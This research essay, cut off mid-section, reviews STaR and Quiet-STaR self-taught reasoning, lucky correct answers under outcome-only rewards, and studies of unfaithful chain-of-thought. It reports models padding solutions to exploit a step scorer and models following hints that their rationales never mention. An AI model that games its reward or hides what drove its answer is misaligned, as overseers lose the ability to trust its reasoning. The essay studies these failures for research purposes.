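# The limits of Eric Zelikman's self-taught reasoning: unfaithful rationales and lucky correct answers

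## What do STaR and Quiet-STaR reward?

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, trains a language model on reasoning that the model itself has written. A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Before answering a question, the model can write out its steps, which are called a rationale or chain of thought. Researchers knew in 2022 that rationales often improve answers, but to get good ones they had to either pay people to write thousands of examples or put a handful of examples in the prompt and accept lower accuracy. STaR avoids this choice by having the model write the rationales and training it on the ones that end in the right answer. Quiet-STaR, from 2024, applies the idea to ordinary text that contains no questions.

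Eric Zelikman, the first author of both papers, wrote STaR as a doctoral candidate at Stanford, was then an early employee of the AI company xAI, and is now co-founder and chief executive of the start-up humans&, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Humans& Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation*. He wrote STaR with Yuhuai Wu, Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman, and Quiet-STaR with Georges Harik, Yijia Shao, Varuna Jayasiri, Nick Haber and Goodman.

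### The STaR loop

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers but no worked reasoning, and a few-shot seed of about ten questions with written rationales.

1. Put the seed in front of a new question. The model imitates the format and writes a rationale followed by an answer.
2. Compare the answer with the answer key. Keep the rationale if the two match and throw it away if they don't.
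3. Return to each question the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt, and have the model write a rationale for it. Keep this rationale if it does end in the marked answer.
4. Fine-tune the original model (that is, train it further) on everything kept in steps 2 and 3.
5. Use the fine-tuned model to write the next round of rationales, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

To avoid overfitting, STaR starts each round of fine-tuning from the original pretrained model instead of the previous round's model, so only text carries over between rounds. If the model develops a bad reasoning pattern in round three, the pattern reaches round four through the rationales that passed the check.

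The paper calls step 3 rationalization. A loop that trains only on successes learns nothing from the questions the model fails and eventually stalls, and rationalization is a way to get those questions into the training set. One of the seed questions asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. In the version for rationalization, "grocery cart" is marked "CORRECT" in the list of choices, and the rationale underneath supports that answer. New questions follow in the same format, so the model sees the correct answer and can work backwards from it. The researchers delete the hint before fine-tuning, so the training example looks as though the model reasoned its way to the answer from the question alone, even though it was given the answer. In the final run on a commonsense benchmark, 8.5% of the training questions were added this way, compared with 78.2% that the model had answered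 without a hint.

### What the objective contains

Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th question, $y_i$ for its answer in the key, and $r$ and $a$ for a rationale and answer that the model $M$ produces. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to maximizing

$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{r,a}\big[\mathbf{1}[a = y_i]\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a = y_i]$ equals 1 when the answer matches the key and 0 when it doesn't, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}_{r,a}$ averages over everything the model might write in reply to the question. To improve the model, training follows the gradient:

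$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{r,a}\big[\mathbf{1}[a = y_i]\; \nabla \log p_M(r, a \mid x_i)\big].$$

The second factor is the change in the model's parameters that would make this rationale and answer more probable, and the first factor determines whether that change is made. The rationale appears only in the second factor, and no term measures its quality. A careful derivation and a non sequitur both get a weight of 1 if they end in the right answer.

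There is another way to see this. The expected value of an indicator is just a probability, so the objective reduces to

$$J = \sum_i p_M(y_i \mid x_i) = \sum_i \sum_r p_M(r \mid x_i)\, p_M(y_i \mid x_i, r).$$

A rationale is therefore rewarded only for helping to produce the answer in the key. This is still useful if bad reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, because a filter on answers will then favour good reasoning without inspecting it. The STaR paper explicitly assumes that "rationales that lead to correct answers are of better quality" than the rest, and lists among its contributions that the method works "without needing to check new rationales' correctness". Skipping that check saves labour, but it also lets unsound rationales through when they reach the right answer.

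In practice, STaR departs from the formula. The formula averages over many attempts, but the model writes only one per question, choosing the most probable token at each step. Training also takes several gradient steps on the same batch. Rationalization departs further because its rationales come from a model that has seen the answer. None of these departures adds a check on the reasoning.

### The scores, as history

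The experiments used GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters, which is small by present standards. CommonsenseQA contains five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems that take two to eight steps of calculation.

| GPT-J, accuracy in % | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, answer only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
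| Few-shot, with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

STaR's score of 72.5% drew attention because a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger than STaR's model, fine-tuned on the answers alone, reached 73.0%. Humans score 89% on the same questions. In a third test, adding two numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, while a model trained on answers without any working reached 76.3%.

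The more relevant comparison here is between the model trained to answer directly, which scored 60.0%, and STaR, which scored 68.8%. Both had the same questions and answer key to learn from, and STaR ended up training on only about 70% of the questions. Writing rationales before answering did make the answers better, and anyone who claims the rationales do nothing has to explain that gap. But accuracy, like STaR's filter, depends only on whether the final answers are right, so models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much of their reasoning is good.

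### Quiet-STaR

STaR needs a dataset of questions and answers that someone has assembled. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Quiet-STaR* by treating any text as a source of questions. At each point in the text, the question is what comes next, and the answer is the text that follows. They continued training Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on web text, mostly from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages.

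After every token in the text, the model writes a thought, which is a short hidden passage between two special markers. It writes the thoughts for all positions in parallel, using only the preceding text and what it has already written of that thought. In this respect Quiet-STaR is stricter than rationalization, because the model never sees the answer while writing a thought.

The model then predicts the next token twice, once with the thought and once without. A small additional network, the mixing head, uses the internal states behind the two predictions to compute a weight for blending them into the final prediction. Early in training, the thoughts are unfamiliar to the model and make its predictions worse, so the mixing head lets the model rely on them gradually. When the researchers removed the mixing head and used only the prediction made after the thought, the model quickly learned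 to ignore its thoughts, and its performance on other tasks did not improve.

To score a thought, the method samples several at the same position and compares them. The reward for thought $j$ is

$$r_j = \log p_j(\text{following text}) - \log \bar p(\text{following text}),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the blended prediction gives to the next few tokens of the page, and $\bar p$ is the average of that probability over the sampled thoughts. Suppose there are two thoughts, and the real continuation gets a probability of 0.04 after one and 0.01 after the other. The average is 0.025. The first thought earns $\log(0.04/0.025) \approx 0.47$ and the second about $-0.92$. Training then makes the first thought more probable in proportion to its reward. The researchers found training more stable when they left negative rewards out, though they note that this may introduce some bias. A thought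 that does worse than average is simply passed over, much as STaR passes over a rationale with a wrong answer.

This scheme rewards thoughts that help the model predict the text that follows, whether or not they look like reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from a passage on how magnesium nitride forms. The thought begins to recall the equation of the reaction, which helps the model predict that the next step is to heat the metal. In another passage, about proving two sets equal, the upcoming text is about how one half of the proof tends to be the trickiest for students. The useful thought there reads "in some sense - to be the more difficult", which is a good guess at the coming words but contains no inference.

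The researchers tested the trained model zero-shot, with no examples in the prompt and no training on the tasks. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, and longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training on C4, a more general collection of web text, helped less (8.1% and 42.6%). On the web text itself, the average token became barely easier to predict, and the benefit was concentrated in a minority of hard tokens. These results aren't comparable with STaR's, which come from a different model trained on the benchmarks' own questions, but they do show that rewarding a model for predicting web pages can improve its answers to questions it wasn't trained on.

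### Right, sound and faithful

Both papers report gains in right answers, which don't necessarily reflect better reasoning. To keep the two separate, it helps to define three terms. An answer is right when it matches the key. A rationale is sound when its steps are correct and support the answer. A rationale is faithful when it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, whether or not that process was good.

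Suppose a model is asked for the area, in square metres, of a square garden with sides of 4 metres. It writes that the garden has four sides of 4 metres each, adds them up, and answers 16. The answer is correct, but the rationale is unsound because the model calculated the perimeter, which happens to be the same number. The rationale is still faithful if the model really reached its answer by adding the sides. If it had instead recalled 16 from a nearly identical exercise and written the same addition in front of it, the rationale would be neither sound nor faithful, but the answer would still be correct.

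Now suppose the model recalls 16 in the same way but writes that area is side times side, and 4 × 4 = 16. That rationale is sound but unfaithful. If a model instead adds two of the sides, writes 4 + 4 = 8 and answers 8, its rationale is faithful, but its method and answer are wrong.

The check can reject a sound rationale. On the garden question, correct steps can only lead to 16, so this would happen only if the key had a misprint, such as 12. (If the model had merely recalled the 16, its rationale would then have soundness but neither of the other two properties.) On questions of everyday judgement, it can happen without a misprint. One item in CommonsenseQA has Billy buying coffee while he waits for his wife to arrive from France, and asks where he might have been. The options include both an airport and a train station. The keyed answer is the train station, so a sensible argument for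 the airport fails the check, even though Zelikman and colleagues themselves cite the question as fundamentally ambiguous.

With a correct answer key, STaR's filter keeps every rationale for the garden question that ends in 16 and drops the one that ends in 8. It checks only whether the final answer is correct. This can select for sound reasoning to the extent that sound reasoning and correct answers go together in a given task. Faithfulness is even less closely tied to correct answers, and neither STaR nor Quiet-STaR tests for it.

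### The same signal in later models

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on outcome rewards that a program can check. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a number matches the answer key or a piece of code passes a set of tests. Much of the skill of today's reasoning models comes from this kind of training. SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning in general is a common way to build them. Zelikman later oversaw the scaling of reinforcement learning for the reasoning version of Grok 3 at xAI, Chowdhry reports.

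STaR's indicator is a verifiable reward in this sense. Quiet-STaR resembles RLVR less closely, because it scores a thought by the probability of the next words in a text and has no final answer to check. RLVR also differs from STaR in that it usually samples many attempts at each question, keeps updating the same model instead of returning to the original, and often makes failed attempts less probable as well as making successful ones more probable. Evidence from RLVR is therefore directly relevant to STaR when the result depends on rewarding the answer alone, and less directly relevant when it depends on heavy sampling or learning from failures.

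## How does wrong reasoning pass the answer check, and does training on it do harm?

STaR assumes that rationales leading to right answers are better on average than those leading to wrong ones, which can be true even if many bad rationales pass the answer check. Zelikman and colleagues give examples in an appendix to the STaR paper, all with correct answers but flawed reasoning. A right answer that follows an unsound rationale is a lucky correct answer or, in much of the literature, a false positive.

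The mildest fault in the collection is to restate the question as a requirement and then assert that the chosen option meets it. In one rationale, the answer must be something people get from learning about science, learning about science increases knowledge, so the answer is increased knowledge. A worse version begs the question. Asked what small thing happens to a singer who catches his foot on a wire, the model starts by requiring something that would make the singer stumble and concludes "stumble". In rarer cases the model gives no argument and just names an option. In others it asserts a fact that isn't in the question, such as writing that a bottle is broken when asked what might happen to it. The last fault is the red herring. In one question, a squirrel runs up to its home, and the model has to say where a small dog is likely to be barking. It writes, "Squirrels are not small dogs.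 Therefore, the answer is tree". Most of these rationales contain no false statement, but they are unsound because the steps don't support the answer.

Lucky answers are easy to get in multiple choice, but they also occurred on GSM8K, where the answer is a number. When the model's solution had a different number of calculation steps from the human one, it was usually shorter. Zelikman and colleagues report that when it was much shorter, the model had typically made mistakes and reached the right number by accident, just as adding up the sides of the 4-metre garden gives the right number for its area. Some short solutions were valid, though. In one problem, a driver with 180 bottles of cider, beer and mixed drinks leaves half of each kind at the first house. The reference solution takes seven steps, while the model simply halved 180. A filter that removed short solutions would also discard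 valid ones like this.

### How many lucky answers get through

The appendices give examples, not rates, but a made-up case shows what the rate depends on. Suppose a model reasons soundly, and therefore correctly, on 40% of questions and guesses on the other 60%. If a guess is right with probability $g$, the unsound share of the rationales that STaR keeps is

$$\frac{0.6\,g}{0.4 + 0.6\,g}.$$

| Kind of question | Chance that a guess is right | Unsound share of kept rationales |
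|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 43% |
| Five options, educated guess | 30% | 31% |
| Five options, blind guess | 20% | 23% |
| Open answer | 1% | 1.5% |

The educated guess is realistic, because simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question score about 30% on CommonsenseQA without any reasoning. Addition belongs near the bottom of the table, because a wrong scratchpad (the written column-by-column working) almost always produced a wrong sum. Zelikman and colleagues list the top row, binary decisions, among STaR's limitations because such tasks yield many poor rationales. They leave filtering out bad reasoning in these settings as an open problem.

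Even in the yes/no case, the filter raises the share of sound rationales from 40% of what the model writes to 57% of what STaR keeps. The assumption therefore holds, but 43% of the training set is still unsound.

Sampling more answers per question raises the unsound share of the rationales that pass the answer check. An obvious alternative to rationalization is to attempt each question many times at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token. In the five-option example, ten blind guesses would include a right answer on 89% of the questions the model can't reason through. If STaR kept one success per question, the unsound share would rise from 23% to 57%. When Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, the resulting models were consistently worse than those from STaR without rationalization. They attribute this to the lucky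 answers, which they say prevent the model from generalizing. On addition, the scratchpads became meaningless and the model stopped improving. This is the most direct evidence of harm in the paper, but a higher temperature also makes the sampled text sloppier in general, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

There is also evidence that ordinary STaR training improved the rationales. The researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly both with few-shot prompting before training and after training. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked three rationales for ten of these questions by how well they justified the answer. The rationales, shown in random order, came from the few-shot model, the STaR-trained model and a human. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one (p = .039).

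The study doesn't test whether the rationales are sound. Raters were told that the answer was correct and asked which text justified it best, so one rationale ranks first even if all three are bad. One item asks what emotion committing murder induces, and the keyed answer is fear. The few-shot rationale is that murder is a crime. The STaR rationale is that people who feel fear are likely to avoid committing murder, which is no reason to think murder induces fear. The human rationale is just "The only feeling." Raters also preferred STaR's rationales to the human ones by a wide margin, but Zelikman and colleagues don't take this as evidence of human-level reasoning. The human dataset was poor, and a newer version of it contained the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" over 400 times.

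### Why unsound steps might fade

The best theoretical defence of STaR comes from Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*. They strip reasoning down to a chain of steps, each with a fixed number of possible states, and leave out rationalization. In the smallest version there are two steps with two states each. Let $p$ be the chance that the model takes the correct step. It reaches the right answer if both steps are correct, with probability $p^2$, or if both are wrong, with probability $(1-p)^2$, because the second error undoes the first. STaR keeps both kinds of chain. If the model then learns to reproduce the kept chains exactly, its chance of a correct step becomes

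$$p' = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

A model that starts with a 0.60 probability of a correct step rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96 over three rounds. The unsound share of the kept chains, $1 - p'$, falls from 31% to 16% to 4%. Each round squares the odds of a correct step, so a small initial advantage grows quickly. A model that starts at 0.50 stays there. Chang and colleagues prove a similar result for longer chains and more states, given a model that starts better than chance.

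The theorem doesn't cover a model that starts below chance, but the same formula would lower a 0.40 probability of a correct step to 0.31, 0.16 and then 0.04, while the share of right answers climbed towards 100%. The model would eventually reach the right answer to every question by taking two wrong steps.

The theory assumes that errors fall evenly on all the wrong states. Chang and colleagues extend the result to uneven errors, but only if each particular wrong step is rarer than a blind pick would make it. A systematic shortcut breaks this condition because the model takes that wrong step more often. The theory also assumes that each step depends only on the one before. Chang and colleagues show that if the second step can also read the question, chains with a wrong first step can stay in the training data forever, because the answer no longer depends on that step. Language models do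 read the whole question, but Chang and colleagues reply that in practice models rely mostly on the last few steps. Their experiments roughly followed the predicted curves, but they had cut the models' context to a single step and pretrained them on data with errors that suited the theory, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the assumptions hold elsewhere.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make a similar argument for RLVR. They analyse GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of attempts at one question, makes those with above-average rewards more probable and makes the others less so. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after a sound rationale, $\beta$ the chance after an unsound one, $\mu$ the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ its standard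 deviation. In a large group, the average push on the two kinds of rationale is

$$\frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} \quad \text{(sound)}, \qquad \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} \quad \text{(unsound)}.$$

If $\alpha > \beta$, the first quantity is positive and the second is negative, because $\mu$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. So sound reasoning becomes more common even though nobody checks it. STaR also assumes that $\alpha > \beta$, but here the assumption is explicit.

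The weak point is that $\beta$ treats all unsound reasoning alike. If one shortcut gives the right answer with probability $\beta_k$, the same formula gives it a push of $(\beta_k - \mu)/\sigma$, which is positive when the shortcut succeeds more often than the model's average attempt. On a hard problem that the model gets right 20% of the time, a memorized answer that is always right gets a strong push, no matter how bad the derivation before it is. Training should therefore make reliable shortcuts more common, even as it makes blind guesses rarer.

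### What researchers have measured

Soon after STaR, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first careful measurement of wrong reasoning behind correct answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, they ran STaR's filter on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, sampling 96 solutions per problem. For each of ten trained systems, human raters looked for the first major mistake in the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems. In some systems, a second model scored the finished solutions and chose among them. It had learned to predict either whether a solution would end in the right answer (an outcome-trained scorer) or whether the steps so far were correct (a step-trained scorer).

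| Training, and how the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers, % | Flawed reasoning among right answers, % (range) |
|---|---|---|
| STaR's filter, majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human solutions, majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| STaR's filter, outcome-trained scorer | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation, step-trained scorer | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the outcome-trained scorer's ratings | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |

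The first two rows have almost the same accuracy, but one in five right answers rests on flawed reasoning after STaR's filter, compared with one in nine after imitation. The ranges are wide and overlap; the low end counts only errors that both raters saw, and the high end counts errors that either saw. STaR's filter cut the model's wrong answers from 41.5% to 23.5% even at a sampling temperature of 1.0, so the collapse that Zelikman and colleagues saw in a much smaller model is not inevitable.

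Later figures for mathematics support the idea that much of the bad reasoning fades with training. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available mathematics model, using Anthropic's Claude as the judge, and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses. In one example, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit. The response starts by weighing 1 + 2 against 3 + 5, which can't work as it supposes because the two sides should differ anyway, yet it still reaches the correct minimum of two weighings. After training with outcome rewards alone, the flawed share was 8%. That second audit covered answers to test problems, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the drop is in the direction Wen and colleagues predict.

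Wen and colleagues also ran a direct test, comparing Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with RLVR. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ attempts had both a right answer and correct reasoning. The trained model did better at every $K$ up to 1,024. On the usual count, which ignores the reasoning, the base model tends to catch up as $K$ grows, which they attribute to lucky answers. A model with only eight billion parameters judged the reasoning, though the researchers checked its reliability by hand.

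Wrong reasoning can also pass the check when the model has a reliable shortcut to the answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a four-billion-parameter model after outcome-only training on competition mathematics. Human annotators sorted its lucky answers into six types, including generalizing from a few cases, dividing without checking for zero, and making errors that happen not to affect the result. In another type, the "miracle step", the correct expression appears without a derivation after working that doesn't lead to it. To find out where the expression comes from, the researchers made the model answer with no working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other types. The researchers think memorization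 from pretraining probably contributes, but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Larger models also gave right answers with unsound reasoning. On 32 questions chosen because the small model had only ever got them right by luck, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were chosen this way, these figures can't give a general rate.

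The clearest case of harm is in binary decisions, as the STaR paper's warning would suggest. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses to a prompt, list their reasons and pick the better one. They then measured the share of a human expert's reasons that each model's list recovered. When training rewarded only correct verdicts, this share fell from 25% to 21%, and from 24% to 17% on a separate creative-writing set. The share of the models' reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The first measure is indirect, since a model can miss an expert's reason and still reason soundly, but one-sided praise is a clear defect in a comparison. Adding a reward for good reasons left the reward for correct verdicts almost unchanged during training, so checking the verdicts alone would not have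 revealed the decline.

### Remedies

Process feedback, a training signal that judges the individual steps, is the most direct remedy. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, it reduced the share of right answers with flawed reasoning to between 3% and 4%. Human step labels are expensive, but a scorer trained on outcome labels did about as well, and its ratings agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warn that it may be specific to GSM8K. Still, it suggests that answer keys contain more information about reasoning than a simple filter extracts.

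But a model can learn to exploit a step scorer too. When Ye and colleagues added the scorer's ratings to the outcome reward, the model learned to pad its solutions with repetitive steps, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 49.9% to 47.3%. Using the scorer only to choose which responses to train on raised accuracy to 51.7% and lowered the flawed share of right answers from 8% to 6%. This filter is fairly imprecise. Dropping the lower-rated half of the correct responses removed 66% of the flawed ones, while dropping half at random would remove about 50%.

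Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with rubrics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. The share of AIME 2024 competition problems with at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to longer and more detailed solutions. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, though it agreed well with human experts and showed no bias towards the rubric-trained model in a manual check. The small scoring model is less reliable, as 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were still lucky.

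For two-way judgements, Wang and colleagues multiplied the outcome reward by a score for how closely the model's reasons matched human ones, so a correct verdict with bad reasons received little reward. One-sided praise almost vanished, and their larger model reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of such judgements, compared with 75.7% with outcome rewards alone. Rewarding the reasons without the verdict failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. The method also requires reasons written by experts.

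Zelikman and Goodman, with Gabriel Poesia and Kanishk Gandhi, took a stricter approach in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023). Their tool, LogicGuide, connects the language model to Peano, a theorem-proving environment that can list every valid next deduction. The model first writes the objects, properties, assumptions and goal in a formal notation. For each inference it marks, it must then choose a deduction from Peano's list before restating it in English. Nothing about trees follows from "squirrels are not small dogs", so the list would not include a conclusion about trees. LogicGuide guarantees only that the formal deductions are valid. If the model mistranslates the question and enters "small dogs bark only at trees" as an assumption, every later deduction can be valid and the argument still wrong. Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that no check at the boundary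 between English and the formal notation can ensure that the model has read the English correctly.

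## Do the rationales show how the model reached its answer?

A proof checker can verify that a deduction is valid, but not that the model used it to choose its answer. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the STaR paper's appendix on bias and faithfulness, where they write that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure that rationales reflect the model's internal processing. A model could pick an answer immediately and then write a justification for it. If a bias led it to that answer, the justification might show no trace of the bias.

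The researchers also warn in the appendix that STaR amplifies whatever leads to correct answers on a dataset, so a bias that helps predict the answer key will grow stronger. Rationalization makes this worse because it elicits biased answers that the model might not have given on its own. The researchers are encouraged by questions where gender is irrelevant and the model leaves it out of its explanation. Asked where a woman could store her sunglasses, the model writes that sunglasses belong in purses and answers "purse". But the model could write the same rationale even if the word "woman" had influenced its answer. To find out, one would have to change "woman" to "man" and see whether the answer changes, and the researchers report no such test in the appendix.

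In the Quiet-STaR paper, Zelikman and colleagues go further and say it is "impossible to know" whether the written reasoning represents the model's internal processing. They add that nothing stops the model from adopting harmful or biased reasoning if it is useful, and that it is unclear what the rationales are good for beyond improving predictions. "Impossible" is right if it means that the text alone can't reveal the whole process, but researchers can rule out some explanations by altering the rationale or the prompt and seeing how the answer changes.

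### Rationales written towards a known answer

Rationalization is the part of STaR most open to suspicion, because the model sees the answer before it writes the rationale. The paper prints a random sample of rationalizations from the model before any fine-tuning. One question asks where a town's courthouse is likely to be, and the correct answer is "center of town". The model writes that the capital city is the location of the capital of a state, and concludes "center of town". "Capital city" was one of the other options, so the argument supports a different answer. The rationale still passes the check and enters the training set, because its final answer is correct. The paper notes that some of these rationalizations look more like template-matching than reasoning.

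The ambiguous question about where Billy waited for his wife is a clearer case. The model writes that the airport is a place where people can wait for flights, then answers "train station". This came from a variant of STaR in which the researchers left the hint in some training examples so that the model wouldn't lose the ability to rationalize. The model learned that the marked option was always the answer, and the text between the hint and the answer no longer affected its choice.

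In the main version, the model copied the marked answer less automatically. It failed to answer 21.8% of the CommonsenseQA training questions without help. During rationalization, when the correct answer was marked, it reached that answer on 8.5% of the training questions, or only about 39% of those it had failed.

A little probability shows what rationalization ought to do and where it can go wrong. Zelikman and colleagues describe it as sampling rationales given both the question $x$ and the answer $y$. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

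$$p_M(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p_M(r \mid x)\; p_M(y \mid x, r)}{p_M(y \mid x)}.$$

The factor $p_M(y \mid x, r)$ is the chance that the model would reach the answer from this rationale without a hint. Exact sampling would therefore favour rationales that lead to the answer, and the courthouse text would rarely appear. A prompt with the answer marked only imitates this distribution, because the model can copy the marked answer regardless of its rationale. One remedy would be to delete the mark, keep the rationale and ask for the answer again, but STaR does not do this.

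Rationalization may teach a model to justify answers after the fact, but this is an inference. In the finished training example, the rationale comes before the answer and no hint is visible, so the rationale can influence the answer, though it may not. *SCOTT* (2023), a paper on training small models with a larger model's rationales, prefers this order because a rationale written after the answer can't affect the decision. To test the inference directly, researchers would need to train one model with rationalization and one without, then measure how far each relies on its rationales. The STaR paper compares the two versions only on accuracy, and the main studies of faithfulness used other models.

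### Altering the rationale

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's rationales in four ways. The model was a 175-billion-parameter dialogue assistant that Anthropic had trained with human feedback, and it wrote the rationales while answering questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

Two of the alterations test whether the answer depends on the rationale. In the first, the researchers cut the rationale off after each sentence and asked for the answer early. In the second, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The rationale clearly affected the answer to one algebra problem, which says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model originally chose the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the rationale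 to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%.

The last two columns of this table show how often the answer changed when the researchers cut or altered the rationale, averaged over the points where they did so. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without → with rationale, % | Cut short | Mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 → 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
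| LogiQA (logic) | 42 → 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 → 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 → 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 → 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the science questions, the model had mostly settled on its answer before it wrote a rationale. On LogiQA, it relied on its rationales, but they barely improved its accuracy. A rise in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a model uses its rationales.

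The other two alterations test for hidden benefits. Lanham and colleagues replaced the text with rows of dots to test whether a rationale helps only by giving the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it answers. Accuracy didn't rise, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. To test whether the wording carries information in a code that people can't read, they had a model reword the rationales without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks.

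None of these tests can prove that a rationale is faithful. The model that recalls 16 for the garden's area and then writes out side times side would still answer 16 if its rationale were cut, which correctly suggests that the text did not affect the answer. But if changing the text does change the answer, that shows only that the model used the text. Something the text leaves out may also have influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to compare with.

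They also found that larger models relied less on their rationales. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a rationale more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. In tests on addition, reliance fell as models grew and as the sums got easier. The natural explanation is that a rationale adds little when a model can already answer the question without it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) argues that this measure of reliance is too crude to measure faithfulness, because a normalized version of it closely tracks accuracy across several model families. It seems right to me that the measure shouldn't be called "faithfulness", but it still shows when a rationale has no effect on the answer.

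*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern in newer reasoning models, where larger models depended less on the written steps and recovered better from inserted errors. The larger models could be reasoning better internally, or they could have memorized the answers.

Lanham and colleagues did not test any STaR-trained models. They suspect that models without training on human feedback rely more on their own text, because these models learn only to continue text plausibly. GPT-J had no training on human feedback before STaR, so its rationales may have influenced its answers more than the table suggests.

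### Hints that the rationale leaves out

Another kind of test changes the prompt and lets the model write its own rationale. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the few-shot examples in the prompt were biased towards a particular answer. The model's answer followed the bias, but its rationale gave a different explanation and never mentioned the examples. The test can show that something missing from the rationale influenced the answer, but not how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the influence themselves.

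Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and again found answers that followed a hint the rationale didn't mention. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reran the test on three open models with three to eight billion parameters. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one, their automated judge found no mention of the hint. The judge caught only 31% of the mentions that people found, so the exact rate is uncertain. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, though at fairly low rates.

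One of Zaman and Srivastava's hints closely resembles STaR's rationalization prompt, which marks the right answer "CORRECT". The researchers put black squares beside the correct option in the worked examples and beside a chosen option in the new question. The models almost never mentioned the squares. STaR's seed rationales don't mention the mark either, so in the variant that kept some hints in training, the model practised using a hint without mentioning it, which is unfaithful by this test's standard. The main version deletes the hint from the training data, and it is unknown whether the habit carries over.

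### Training on outcomes alone

The most relevant recent experiment for STaR is in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an openly available model with three billion parameters, using RLVR on 40 tasks that a program can mark. They used two measures to compare how much the model's answers relied on its rationales before and after training.

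Causal importance is a more fine-grained version of the test that cuts the rationale short. The researchers stop the reasoning after each token, force an answer, and compare the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. If the average difference is near zero, the answer was already fixed before the reasoning began.

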